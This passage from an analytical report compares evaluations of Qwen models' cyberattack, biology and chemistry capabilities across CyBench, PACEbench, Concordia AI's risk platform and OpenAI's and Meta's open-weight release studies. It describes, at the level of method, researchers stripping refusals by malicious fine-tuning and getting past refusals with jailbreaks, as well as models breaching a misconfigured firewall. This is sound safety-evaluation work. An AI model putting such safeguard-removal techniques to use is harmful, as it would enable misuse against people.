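| Qwen3-32B, direct | 88.2 | 5.0 | 2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.9 | 10.0 | 4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.0 | 25.0 | 10 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 81.4 | 17.5 | 7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 90.8 | 20.0 | 8 | 26.7 |
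| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 91.1 | 22.5 | 9 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 92.2 | 22.5 | 9 | 31.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.6 | 22.5 | 9 | 38.3 |

Qwen3-32B solved as many tasks as GPT-4o, two fewer than o4-mini and three fewer than DeepSeek-R1, which scored highest in the study. Each model had one run per task, so gaps of two or three tasks could easily disappear on a repeat. The gap between Qwen3-32B and the Qwen2.5 models is more convincing because it fits the pattern in the rest of the table.

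Knowledge scores were a poor guide to attack skill. Qwen2.5-32B matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SecBench, a knowledge test, but solved only one CyBench task, while Claude solved nine. Qwen2.5-7B answered 86.6% of the knowledge questions correctly but solved no CyBench tasks.

Qwen3-32B solved seven tasks when it reasoned before acting and two when it did not. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved four, while Qwen2.5-32B solved one. Reasoning barely changed the knowledge scores. The laboratory's explanation is that reasoning lets a model turn what it knows into a plan it can carry out and adjust. Anyone running an open Qwen3 model can switch reasoning on, so the higher score is the relevant one.

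The laboratory also judged each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. Nearly all the tasks that any model solved had taken that team less than 11 minutes. Qwen3-32B solved the main exception, a task that had taken 132 minutes, and no model solved a harder one. One success is weak evidence of unusual ability. The tasks came from past competitions and the agent could search the internet, so the model may have found a published solution or seen one in training.

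The 18 models, some run in two modes, produced 90 successes, 83 of them on the first submission, so extra submissions would have helped little. The message limit probably mattered more, since weaker models such as Qwen2.5-7B tended to run out of rounds. Qwen2.5-72B more often confidently submitted wrong answers. In both cases, the models rarely corrected their own mistakes.

Some statements in the laboratory's discussion don't match its table. The discussion attributes the 25% score to DeepSeek-V3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, and lists Qwen2.5-32B among models that solved nothing. The table is probably right, because its scores add up to exactly 90 successes.

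### The first PACEbench

In CyBench the agent knows that its target has a weakness. Real attackers often don't know which machine is vulnerable, and may have to break into several in turn. The laboratory designed PACEbench to include these difficulties.

The first version had 15 scenarios. Nine were single machines with a publicly known flaw (30% of the score), and three were networks of several machines (20%). One was a chain, in which breaking into the first machine gave access to the next (20%). The last two put the target behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests (30%). Each model had up to five attempts per scenario, with up to 150 steps in each, and needed to succeed only once.

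Qwen3-32B, with reasoning, was the only Qwen model to score any points. It earned 10, which is what a model would get for three of the nine single machines if each counted equally. Every closed model scored higher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 41.7.

Qwen3-32B got further in the chain than its score suggests, because the scoring formula gave credit only for a complete chain. According to the laboratory, Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got into the first machine but stalled at the next one. The laboratory found that models failed to use what they had learned from the first machine or lost track of the overall goal.

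Some of the strongest models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got past the first firewall, which the laboratory had deliberately misconfigured. None got past the second, which had a full, up-to-date set of rules. Qwen3-32B's total is too low for it to have got past either firewall.

### Where the cyber yellow line falls

For both tests, the safety score is one minus the success rate. The laboratory set the yellow line at 0.6 on CyBench and 0.5 on PACEbench. A model would cross it by solving more than 16 of the 40 CyBench tasks or scoring more than 50 points on PACEbench.

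DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the lines on CyBench, where it solved ten tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest on PACEbench. Qwen3-32B was far from both lines, with safety scores of 0.825 on CyBench and 0.9 on PACEbench. Unlike the biological and chemical scores, the cyber scores do not include refusal rates, so they are easier to apply to an open model.

The lines have a weak basis. The laboratory proposed them from its own results, with no human baseline like the one for laboratory troubleshooting and no estimate of the harm a model at that level could do. It could as easily have set the CyBench line at 20% success, which four of the Western and DeepSeek models would have crossed but Qwen3-32B would not have.

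Despite its headline result, the laboratory said it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow lines, and it advised developers to strengthen safeguards for any model close to those lines. The tests did not cover social engineering or malware writing. Qwen's CyBench scores come from one short run per task and are lower bounds.

The laboratory described the red line as an AI system able to cause real-world destruction through cyberattack, but gave no numerical threshold. It said existing benchmarks were not realistic enough to test for this. It wants trials in detailed simulations of critical infrastructure, with security professionals making the final judgement.

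### The larger PACEbench

A second version appeared in October 2025. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, who include several of the laboratory's researchers, expanded the test to 32 environments:

- 17 single machines, each with a known flaw. Where figures exist, between 30% and 87% of human practitioners had succeeded against them on a Chinese training platform.
- Seven "blended" networks with several machines or services, where the model isn't told how many are vulnerable.
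- Five chains of three flaws each.
- Three defended targets, each behind a different open-source firewall in its latest stable version.

PACEbench builds its networks and chains almost entirely from the flaws used on the single machines, so a fall in a model's score from one group to the next mostly reflects the harder setting. The three versions of the results are easy to confuse because all are called PACEbench.

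| | July 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 15 | 32 | 32 |
| Weights (single, several, chained, defended) | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| Best score | 0.417 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.241 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.335 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Best Qwen score | 0.100 (Qwen3-32B) | 0.024 (Qwen3-32B) | 0.190 (Qwen3-Max) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.417 to 0.241 between the first two versions, even though the model had not changed. The new test is harder, so a model would have to be considerably more capable to reach a yellow line at 0.5 than it did in July.

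Qwen3-32B broke into two of the 17 single machines and nothing else. Liu, Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Qwen3-32B's window held about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), against 200,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Long attacks produce long records of commands and results, and the model often ran out of room and stopped. Refusals probably don't explain the low score. The researchers report that some OpenAI models occasionally refused the work, but other companies' models generally did not. DeepSeek-R1, which scored zero, may be an exception. The researchers treat its score as an outlier caused by either technical problems or strong safety training.

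Scores also depended on the agent software used with the model. The researchers wrote their own agent, PACEagent, which divides an attack into phases and condenses its record of the attack as it grows. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PACEagent scored 65% higher than CAI, an existing open-source agent, on the same tests.

### Qwen3-Max in February 2026

Liu and colleagues tested ten newer models in the 32 environments for their February 2026 report. As in October, each model had up to five attempts at each target, with at most 80 steps for single machines and 150 for everything else.

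| Model | Weights | Single | Blended | Chained | Defended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking (Anthropic) | Closed | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Closed | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | Closed | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
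| GLM-4.7 (Z.AI) | Open | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (MiniMax) | Open | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | Open | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

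Qwen3-Max's total is the weighted sum of its four scores:

0.2 × 0.350 + 0.3 × 0.260 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.070 + 0.078 + 0.040 + 0 = 0.188

The published total is 0.190, and the small difference comes from rounding. The column scores fit a count of the individual flaws that a model exploited, of which there are 19 in the networks and 15 in the chains. The formula in the report instead gives one point for each completed network or chain, so a score on seven networks should be a multiple of one seventh, and Qwen3-Max's 0.260 isn't. If the laboratory counted flaws, Qwen3-Max succeeded on 6 of 17 single machines, 5 of 19 flaws in the networks, 2 of 15 in the chains and none of the three defended targets, which gives exactly 0.190.

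Its success rate fell from about a third on single machines to a quarter in networks and an eighth in chains. Liu and colleagues say that the models waste effort on harmless machines or can't tell them from vulnerable ones. That can't be the whole reason for the fall in the networks, because only two of the seven networks contain any harmless services. In the other five, every service is vulnerable, and the model has to divide its steps among three of them.

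Qwen3-Max tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the highest score on the chains. Both of its successes may have been at the first step of a chain, which requires no earlier break-in. No model completed a chain. That is the most important weakness in Qwen3-Max's result, because a real intruder usually has to move from one machine to the next.

Qwen3-Max scored about eight times as high as Qwen3-32B had in October, but it is a much larger model, with over a trillion parameters. The agent may also have differed. Liu and colleagues write that they used CAI, the weaker agent in the October comparison, while the laboratory's web summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, describes PACEagent. If they used CAI, a better agent would probably have raised Qwen3-Max's score.

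### The defended targets

Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls. In their table, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each score 0.333 on the defended targets, which equals one success out of three, and the models' totals include these scores.

The statement may be left over from an earlier version. It was true of the October results, and other passages in the February report repeat wording from July 2025. One of them compares simple and detailed hints, but the description of the newer test doesn't mention them. The table could instead be wrong. MiniMax-M2.1 exploited only one of 19 targets in the networks and none in the chains, so a success against a current firewall would be surprising.

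The web summary includes both the statement and the table, and adds a caption stating that only models with reasoning succeeded. The caption doesn't fit the results either, because the summary classes MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model, and Qwen3-Max, a reasoning model, scored zero. The laboratory does not appear to have published a correction.

Without the disputed credit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fall to 0.268 and GPT-5.2 to 0.213, but Qwen3-Max would still be third. The dispute matters more for open models in general. Liu, Huang and colleagues had said that beating one of these firewalls would mark a critical leap, because the model would need to find a new way around it. If the table is right, an open Chinese model had beaten one by early 2026.

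### The missing open model

The best Qwen result in these tests comes from a closed model. The February report also lists the open Qwen3-235B among its 13 models, but the PACEbench table does not include it or two other open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Tencent's Hunyuan.

A score for Qwen3-235B would be the most informative about Alibaba's open releases at that time. Its context window is 256,000 tokens, eight times as long as the one that limited Qwen3-32B. It would probably score between Qwen3-32B's 0.024 and Qwen3-Max's 0.190, but that range is too wide to be very useful. GLM-4.7, the best open model in the table, scored 0.166, so an open model could come close to Qwen3-Max.

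The report has no new CyBench scores either. Liu and colleagues only summarise the earlier findings, so the laboratory did not test Qwen3-Max or Qwen3-235B on CyBench in either study.

### Using Qwen3-Max for defence

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could repair the systems they attack. Qwen3-Max was one of four models tested, and each acted as both attacker and defender. The attacker had 30 turns to break into a test system and write a report on the flaw. The defender used that report to change the code, with up to three retries. The researchers then checked that the attack no longer worked and that the service still ran, and started another round.

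According to the web summary, the stronger models defended successfully in at least 90% of cases by the fifth round, without disrupting the service. An open model with Qwen3-Max's abilities would offer defenders the same benefit, but an attacker could use only the first half of the process.

### Later Qwen models

The laboratory stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, shortly before Alibaba released the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. By July, *SecRespond* (2026) was testing how well AI agents respond after a break-in, using Qwen3.5 Plus, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.7 Max. Those results concern defensive work, so they can't be used as an attack score.

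No PACEbench scores appear to be public for Qwen models released in 2026, including Qwen3.5, the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen4-Max. The models that the laboratory found to be limited in chained attacks and against firewalls date from January 2026 or earlier. Given what OpenAI's Astra could do by September, the February scores are weak evidence that newer Qwen models would still fail.

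## Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform, 2025 to 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Qwen models at two points in time. Concordia AI, which co-wrote the laboratory's risk framework, built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to follow model families over time, because developers assess their own models by different methods, without independent checks, and one-off outside tests don't show whether risk is rising or falling. The platform runs the same tests on models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The tests cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, meaning the risk that an AI system acts beyond human control.

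### How the platform scores a model

In each area, the platform gives a model a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well it refuses or resists misuse. The Risk Index combines the two scores, rising as a model becomes more capable and falling as its safeguards improve.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also used most of the platform's tests. The biology tests include BioLP-Bench and two parts of LAB-Bench for capability, and the SciKnowEval and SOSBench request sets for refusals. The chemistry tests include the chemical part of WMDP and SOSBench's chemistry prompts. The cyber tests include CyBench, the cyber part of WMDP, and the section of Meta's CyberSecEval 2 that asks a model to exploit flaws in small programs. The platform also uses StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists 31 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around its refusals), and MASK, an honesty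 test that serves as an early warning for loss of control.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's biology results from July 2025 can show how the two scores interact. The capability column below is the unweighted average of BioLP-Bench, Cloning Scenarios and SeqQA, and the refusal column is the average across the two sets of harmful biology requests. Concordia AI's scores for these models may differ.

| Model | Weights | Capability average (%) | Refusal average (%) |
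|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Open | 25 | 46 |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 34 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | Open | 28 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | Open | 24 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 39 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | Closed | 47 | 91 |
| o4-mini | Closed | 51 | 87 |

QwQ-32B is more capable than Qwen2.5-72B and less likely to refuse, so it would have the higher Risk Index under any formula that counts both. Concordia AI uses the same kind of comparison to identify its Risk Pareto Frontier, the models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. In this table, the frontier is QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B with thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. All four are reasoning models, as are most models on Concordia AI's own frontier. Concordia AI found that reasoning models score far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

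The index can also hide risks from open models. Qwen3-32B looks much safer in direct mode than with thinking, but both rows describe the same download, and the user chooses the mode. If someone retrained the open models until they stopped refusing, their refusal figures would fall towards zero, while the two closed models would keep theirs. Only capability would then separate the open models, and DeepSeek-R1, which refuses the most of them here, would be the most worrying.

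### Why Qwen's Risk Index fell

The platform's first edition covers the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by 31% in cyberattack, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. These figures track the record to date, so they don't show declines in particular families. Qwen's index rose sharply early in the year and then fell in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, as did those of DeepSeek and MiniMax. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout.

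A Risk Index can fall because a model refuses more or because it is less capable. In an open model, only the lower capability is hard for a user to reverse. The best evidence on the cause comes from chemistry, where the first edition found that scores on the chemical part of WMDP had risen only slightly in a year and varied little between models. If capability barely varies, a fall in the chemistry index must come mostly from the Safety Score.

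Better refusals are also the likelier explanation in the other two areas, because Alibaba's strongest models were gaining skill over this period, as the laboratory's CyBench and PACEbench results show. Lower capability could still explain the fall in the index if the later Qwen models on the platform were small. A Safety Score can lower the index considerably. GPT and Claude models were among the most capable on the platform and still had consistently low indices.

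The improvement probably didn't come from the open Qwen3 models that Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested, because Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on refused fewer harmful biology requests than Qwen2.5-72B. It more likely came from larger or later open models, or from Alibaba's closed ones. If the closed Qwen3-Max brought the family's index down, the fall would not be evidence of improvement in the models people can download.

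Qwen had room to improve. The next table compares refusal rates across the platform with the laboratory's eight Qwen results from July 2025. Those results come from six models, two of which were tested in two modes.

| Test of refusals | All models on the platform, 2025 Q3 | Qwen results, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, biology | 40% refused more than 80% of requests; 35% refused fewer than half | 1 of 8 above 80%; 3 of 8 below half |
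| SOSBench, biology | 15% refused more than 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% | None above 80%; 4 of 8 below 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | 30% refused more than 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% | None above 80%; 2 of 8 below 40% |

Qwen models had about the same share of very weak results as other models, except on SOSBench's biology prompts, where they did worse. They differed more clearly in having almost no strong results. On StrongReject, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80, so the later Qwen models that Concordia AI tested were still not reliably resistant to jailbreaks.

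### How long better refusals last

Concordia AI published a framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues a year after the first edition's data. It gives reasons to discount a better Safety Score in an open model. It cites research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have done little better, because they tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have recovered it by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tests of these safeguards can also make them look more durable than they are.

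According to Tse and colleagues, removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more in larger models. A good Safety Score would therefore be most misleading for Alibaba's largest open releases, although fewer people have the hardware to run and retrain them.

The framework divides potential users of an open model into four groups: ordinary users who don't modify it, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. A Safety Score describes how a model would behave for ordinary users, unless they download a copy that someone else has modified to remove its refusals.

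Tse and colleagues report that models trained on data with dangerous material filtered out resist malicious retraining far better than models patched after training, and perform no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information through documents or a search tool. On Concordia AI's platform, filtering would show up mainly as a lower Capability Score in the dangerous subject. For an open Qwen model, such a drop would be much more reassuring than a rise in its Safety Score.

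### The record scores of 2025

The first edition also tracked the best score by any model on each cyber test.

| Test | Best score a year earlier | Best score, 2025 Q3 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploiting flaws | 55.4 | 91.7 |
| CyBench | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The CyBench record is the most useful of the three for judging attack skill, and its rise is equivalent to going from 10 solved tasks to 16. Shanghai AI Laboratory set its yellow line at more than 16, so the best model on Concordia AI's platform reached the line but did not cross it. The best model in the laboratory's study, a few months earlier, solved 10, though that study's short single runs may explain some of the difference.

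Qwen3-32B completed seven tasks, well below this record and below the best score of a year earlier, though it was not Alibaba's largest open model.

In biology, four models on the platform, including o4-mini, beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols on BioLP-Bench. Two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, beat them on the cloning tasks. GPT-5 came closest to the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, scoring 71.5 to their 79. The open Qwen models in the laboratory's July study scored far below the experts on all three tests.

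In the first edition, open and closed models were close on average in both capability and safety, except in biology, where open models scored notably lower. The best performers were mostly closed. These results are not specific to Qwen, but they suggest that group averages are a poor guide to the most dangerous models.

### The two editions of 2026

Concordia AI released its report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. According to its *AI Safety in China* newsletter, the main finding was that safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement in safeguards is good news about biological, chemical and cyber risk from closed models, but much less so for open ones.

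The organisation launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July. The headline of its 12 August update was that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a "key threshold".

A severalfold rise is much larger than the first edition's increases of 17% to 50% in a year. Much stronger models had appeared by then, which could explain much of the rise. A new version of the platform may also have changed the tests or the scale. If so, the old and new indices aren't directly comparable. The size of the rise doesn't measure how much more harm the models could do.

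The headline doesn't specify the threshold, which could be a fixed level of the Risk Index or one of the yellow lines in the framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory revised that month. A Risk Index level would be less informative about open models, because a capable model could stay below it by reliably refusing harmful requests.

The headline also does not identify the models, so it is not evidence that an open Qwen release was among them. If a Qwen model crossed the line, it may have been Qwen 3.8, which was still closed when it was previewed in July.

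Concordia AI listed no edition of the platform after version 2.0 in its newsletter up to 29 October. Version 2.0 came before the launch of Qwen4-Max in November, and before any smaller open models that Alibaba may derive from it.

### What the index leaves out

In Concordia AI's open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a maliciously retrained copy of a model before releasing the model openly. None of the benchmarks in the platform's first edition involves retraining, and even StrongReject's 31 jailbreaks leave the model's parameters unchanged.

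The framework also calls for more testing the more danger a release adds to what is already available. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. Based on the 2025 results, the tested open Qwen models would fall into the second group. Tse and colleagues also warn that each increase in risk may look acceptable by itself while the total grows substantially, a concern that applies well to a family with as many releases as Qwen.

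The framework recommends retesting a model whenever its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change significantly. Periodic editions can't do that for Qwen because Alibaba releases models between editions, and the weights may have been public for months by the time a score appears.

The platform and Shanghai AI Laboratory use many of the same benchmarks, so the platform's results aren't fully independent confirmation of the laboratory's findings. A flaw such as the saturation of WMDP affects both. Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, one of Alibaba's main rivals in open models. Nothing in the published scores suggests that this partnership influenced them, and most of the tests are public, so other researchers can check Qwen's results.

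Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 ratings. The other five companies completed it. In this exercise, which differs from Concordia AI's, seven outside reviewers grade each company on 37 indicators, drawing mostly on its policies, research and disclosures. A poor grade would therefore reflect how a company manages risk more than what its models can do.

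## Western developers that used Qwen as a yardstick

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tested Qwen to assess its risks. Three American developers, OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, tested it because each wanted to publish the weights of its own model and needed to know what people could already download. All three concluded that their release would add little to the existing risk.

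| Developer's model | Qwen model tested | Closed model in the comparison | Malicious retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | "Qwen3 Thinking", in biology only | o3 | Of gpt-oss only | Below o3, which OpenAI had placed below High |
| Code World Model (Meta, report of May 2026) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | No | "Moderate" risk |
| Beam (Reflection, report of November 2026) | Qwen 3.8 Max | None | No | "Limited" risk |

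### The marginal-risk argument

The marginal risk of a release is the extra danger it creates, given what people can already obtain. It is small if an attacker can already download an equally capable model. Absolute risk is the danger of the model itself, whatever else is available. OpenAI's High threshold is close to an absolute measure because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021.

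The argument is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall them. For this reason, OpenAI's study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), gave more weight to the comparison with existing models than OpenAI had for its earlier releases.

The weakness of this comparison is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers treat a gain of up to three points on some test as immaterial. If ten of them in turn published a model three points better than the best one available, open models would gain 30 points without any single release counting as material. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of small steps could take open models to the High or Critical level.

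A marginal comparison also doesn't establish how dangerous Qwen is, even if it shows that a new model is no more dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, rejects precedent as a basis for release decisions and calls for demonstrated safety instead. Under that rule, a comparable Qwen model would not by itself justify another release.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

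OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, and its researchers studied the larger one. Refusal rates apply only to the released version, so the researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could and then tested it. They call this method malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to improve at biology, using a web browser, and at capture-the-flag tasks, using a command line. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

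They compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals and with three open models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, Kimi K2 and "Qwen3 Thinking". They don't give the Qwen model's size, but it was probably the updated reasoning version of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which Alibaba released in July 2025. The Qwen model came out too late for outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which included a DeepSeek model from the end of May. The original Qwen3, released in April, would have been in time.

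| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, with written answers | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long questions on biological threats) | Lower | Level with all three, including Qwen |
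| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished laboratory protocols) | Lower | Clearly above all three, including Qwen |

OpenAI published Qwen's scores as a chart, without exact figures in the text. Qwen did best on Gryphon Free Response, where it matched a model that OpenAI had retrained. Some of the comparison models refused these questions at first, and the researchers got past the refusals with jailbreaks and repeated attempts. Qwen was clearly behind on TroubleshootingBench, which is better evidence of practical usefulness because PhD biologists wrote it from procedures that they had used themselves and that are not online.

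The researchers did not test Qwen on cyberattack tasks. Retraining barely improved gpt-oss on these tasks, and it scored below o3 on every test. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and tool use. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks.

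Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models without significantly advancing them. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI did not retrain the other open models or give them a browser, so the comparison was uneven. The researchers say that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. The error was on the cautious side for OpenAI's decision, since stronger rivals would have made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller, but it means the tests did not measure Qwen's worst case.

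The study still suggests that Qwen3 Thinking, as released, was probably below High in biology, because the retrained gpt-oss generally matched or beat it and scored below o3 on three of the four biology tests. Most of gpt-oss's gains in biology came from losing its refusals and learning to browse, and a retrained Qwen would probably gain in the same way. The study did not test a retrained Qwen, but it is unlikely that one would have gone far beyond o3.

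Another result is relevant to Alibaba's later decision to remove attack-related training data from Qwen4-Max. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Even so, gpt-oss scored about the same on biology tests as the closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. Cutting some of the data on a subject evidently does not guarantee that a model will be weaker in it. Tse and colleagues cite research more favourable to filtering, but that research may have involved more thorough filtering.

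### Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing code, with three open models: Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's large coding model from July 2025, has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion run at a time. OpenAI had justified gpt-oss partly by comparing it with Qwen and other open models, and Meta then used gpt-oss as part of its own baseline.

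Meta gave each model ten attempts at every CyBench task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. It applied the same rule to 12 private tasks on exploiting flaws in programs. It also tested the models on ten practice machines from Hack the Box, a training platform for security professionals. Three of the biology tests come from SecureBio. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory work, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with dangerous pathogens, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology. Shanghai AI Laboratory had lacked access to VCT.

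In the table below, scores are percentages unless the row gives a number of tasks. The expert scores for WMDP and BioLP-Bench are the ones Shanghai AI Laboratory used.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 69.0 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 70.5 | n/a |
| CyBench, tasks solved of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 | n/a |
| Hack the Box, machines fully compromised of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
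| Private exploitation tasks, solved of 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | n/a |
| WMDP-Biology | 83.2 | 78.1 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 60.5 |
| WMDP-Chemistry | 65.9 | 64.6 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 43.3 |
| MBCT | 38.5 | 32.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 | 33.0 |
| HPCT | 33.2 | 31.2 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 31.0 |
| VCT, text questions only | 25.7 | 23.8 | 40.7 | 27.3 | 22.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | 12.5 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 38.4 |
| Meta's test on protocols for stand-in organisms | 51.0 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | n/a |

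The CyBench result fills a gap, because Shanghai AI Laboratory had not run the test on any of Alibaba's largest open models. Qwen3-Coder solved ten tasks when given ten attempts at each, well short of the laboratory's yellow line of more than 16. Eight of those were among the 14 easy tasks. On the Hack the Box machines, Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present and, when a model failed a step, gave it the result so it could continue. Qwen3-Coder completed 54% of the steps on average but did not take over any machine.

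Qwen3-Coder was about level with the experts on all three SecureBio biology tests. It scored slightly higher on each, but the margins of error are seven to nine points. Its BioLP-Bench score of 12.5% is lower than the 18.9% that the much smaller Qwen3-32B reached in Shanghai with reasoning switched on. A coding model without a reasoning mode was a poor choice to represent Qwen in biology, and Alibaba already had open models that would probably have done better.

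Meta concluded that CWM consistently performed at or below the level of the other open models in biology and chemistry. On BioLP-Bench, however, CWM beat Qwen3-Coder and Llama 4 Maverick, and only gpt-oss scored higher. Without gpt-oss, CWM would have had the highest score in the group, so the rising baseline made Meta's release easier to justify.

The outcomes Meta's framework is meant to prevent include an automated end-to-end attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network, and the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta rated CWM's risk in these areas as "moderate" and published the model's weights.

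Qwen3-Coder scored at least as high as CWM on ten of the eleven tests in the table. Meta's reasoning about cyberattacks applies fairly well to Qwen3-Coder, because a model that can't take over a practice machine with help is far from breaking into a well-defended company. The biology rating is harder to extend, because both models matched experts on questions about dangerous pathogens. Meta's conclusion there rests mainly on the finding that CWM adds nothing to what is already available.

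Meta did not retrain any of the models. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak, since experts can share altered copies. Meta said it intended to explore retraining in future evaluations. It also noticed models describing how to solve a security task instead of solving it, possibly because of their safety training. The scores may therefore understate what a modified copy of Qwen3-Coder could do.

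Equal scores also don't make two releases equally risky, because CWM is small enough to reach many more users than Qwen3-Coder. Meta's comparison does not account for ease of use, which Wallace and colleagues list among the factors that their own comparison left out.

### Reflection's Beam

Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, announced its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion run at a time. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), Reflection was still doing its final safety tests at the time of the announcement and planned to publish the results with the weights.

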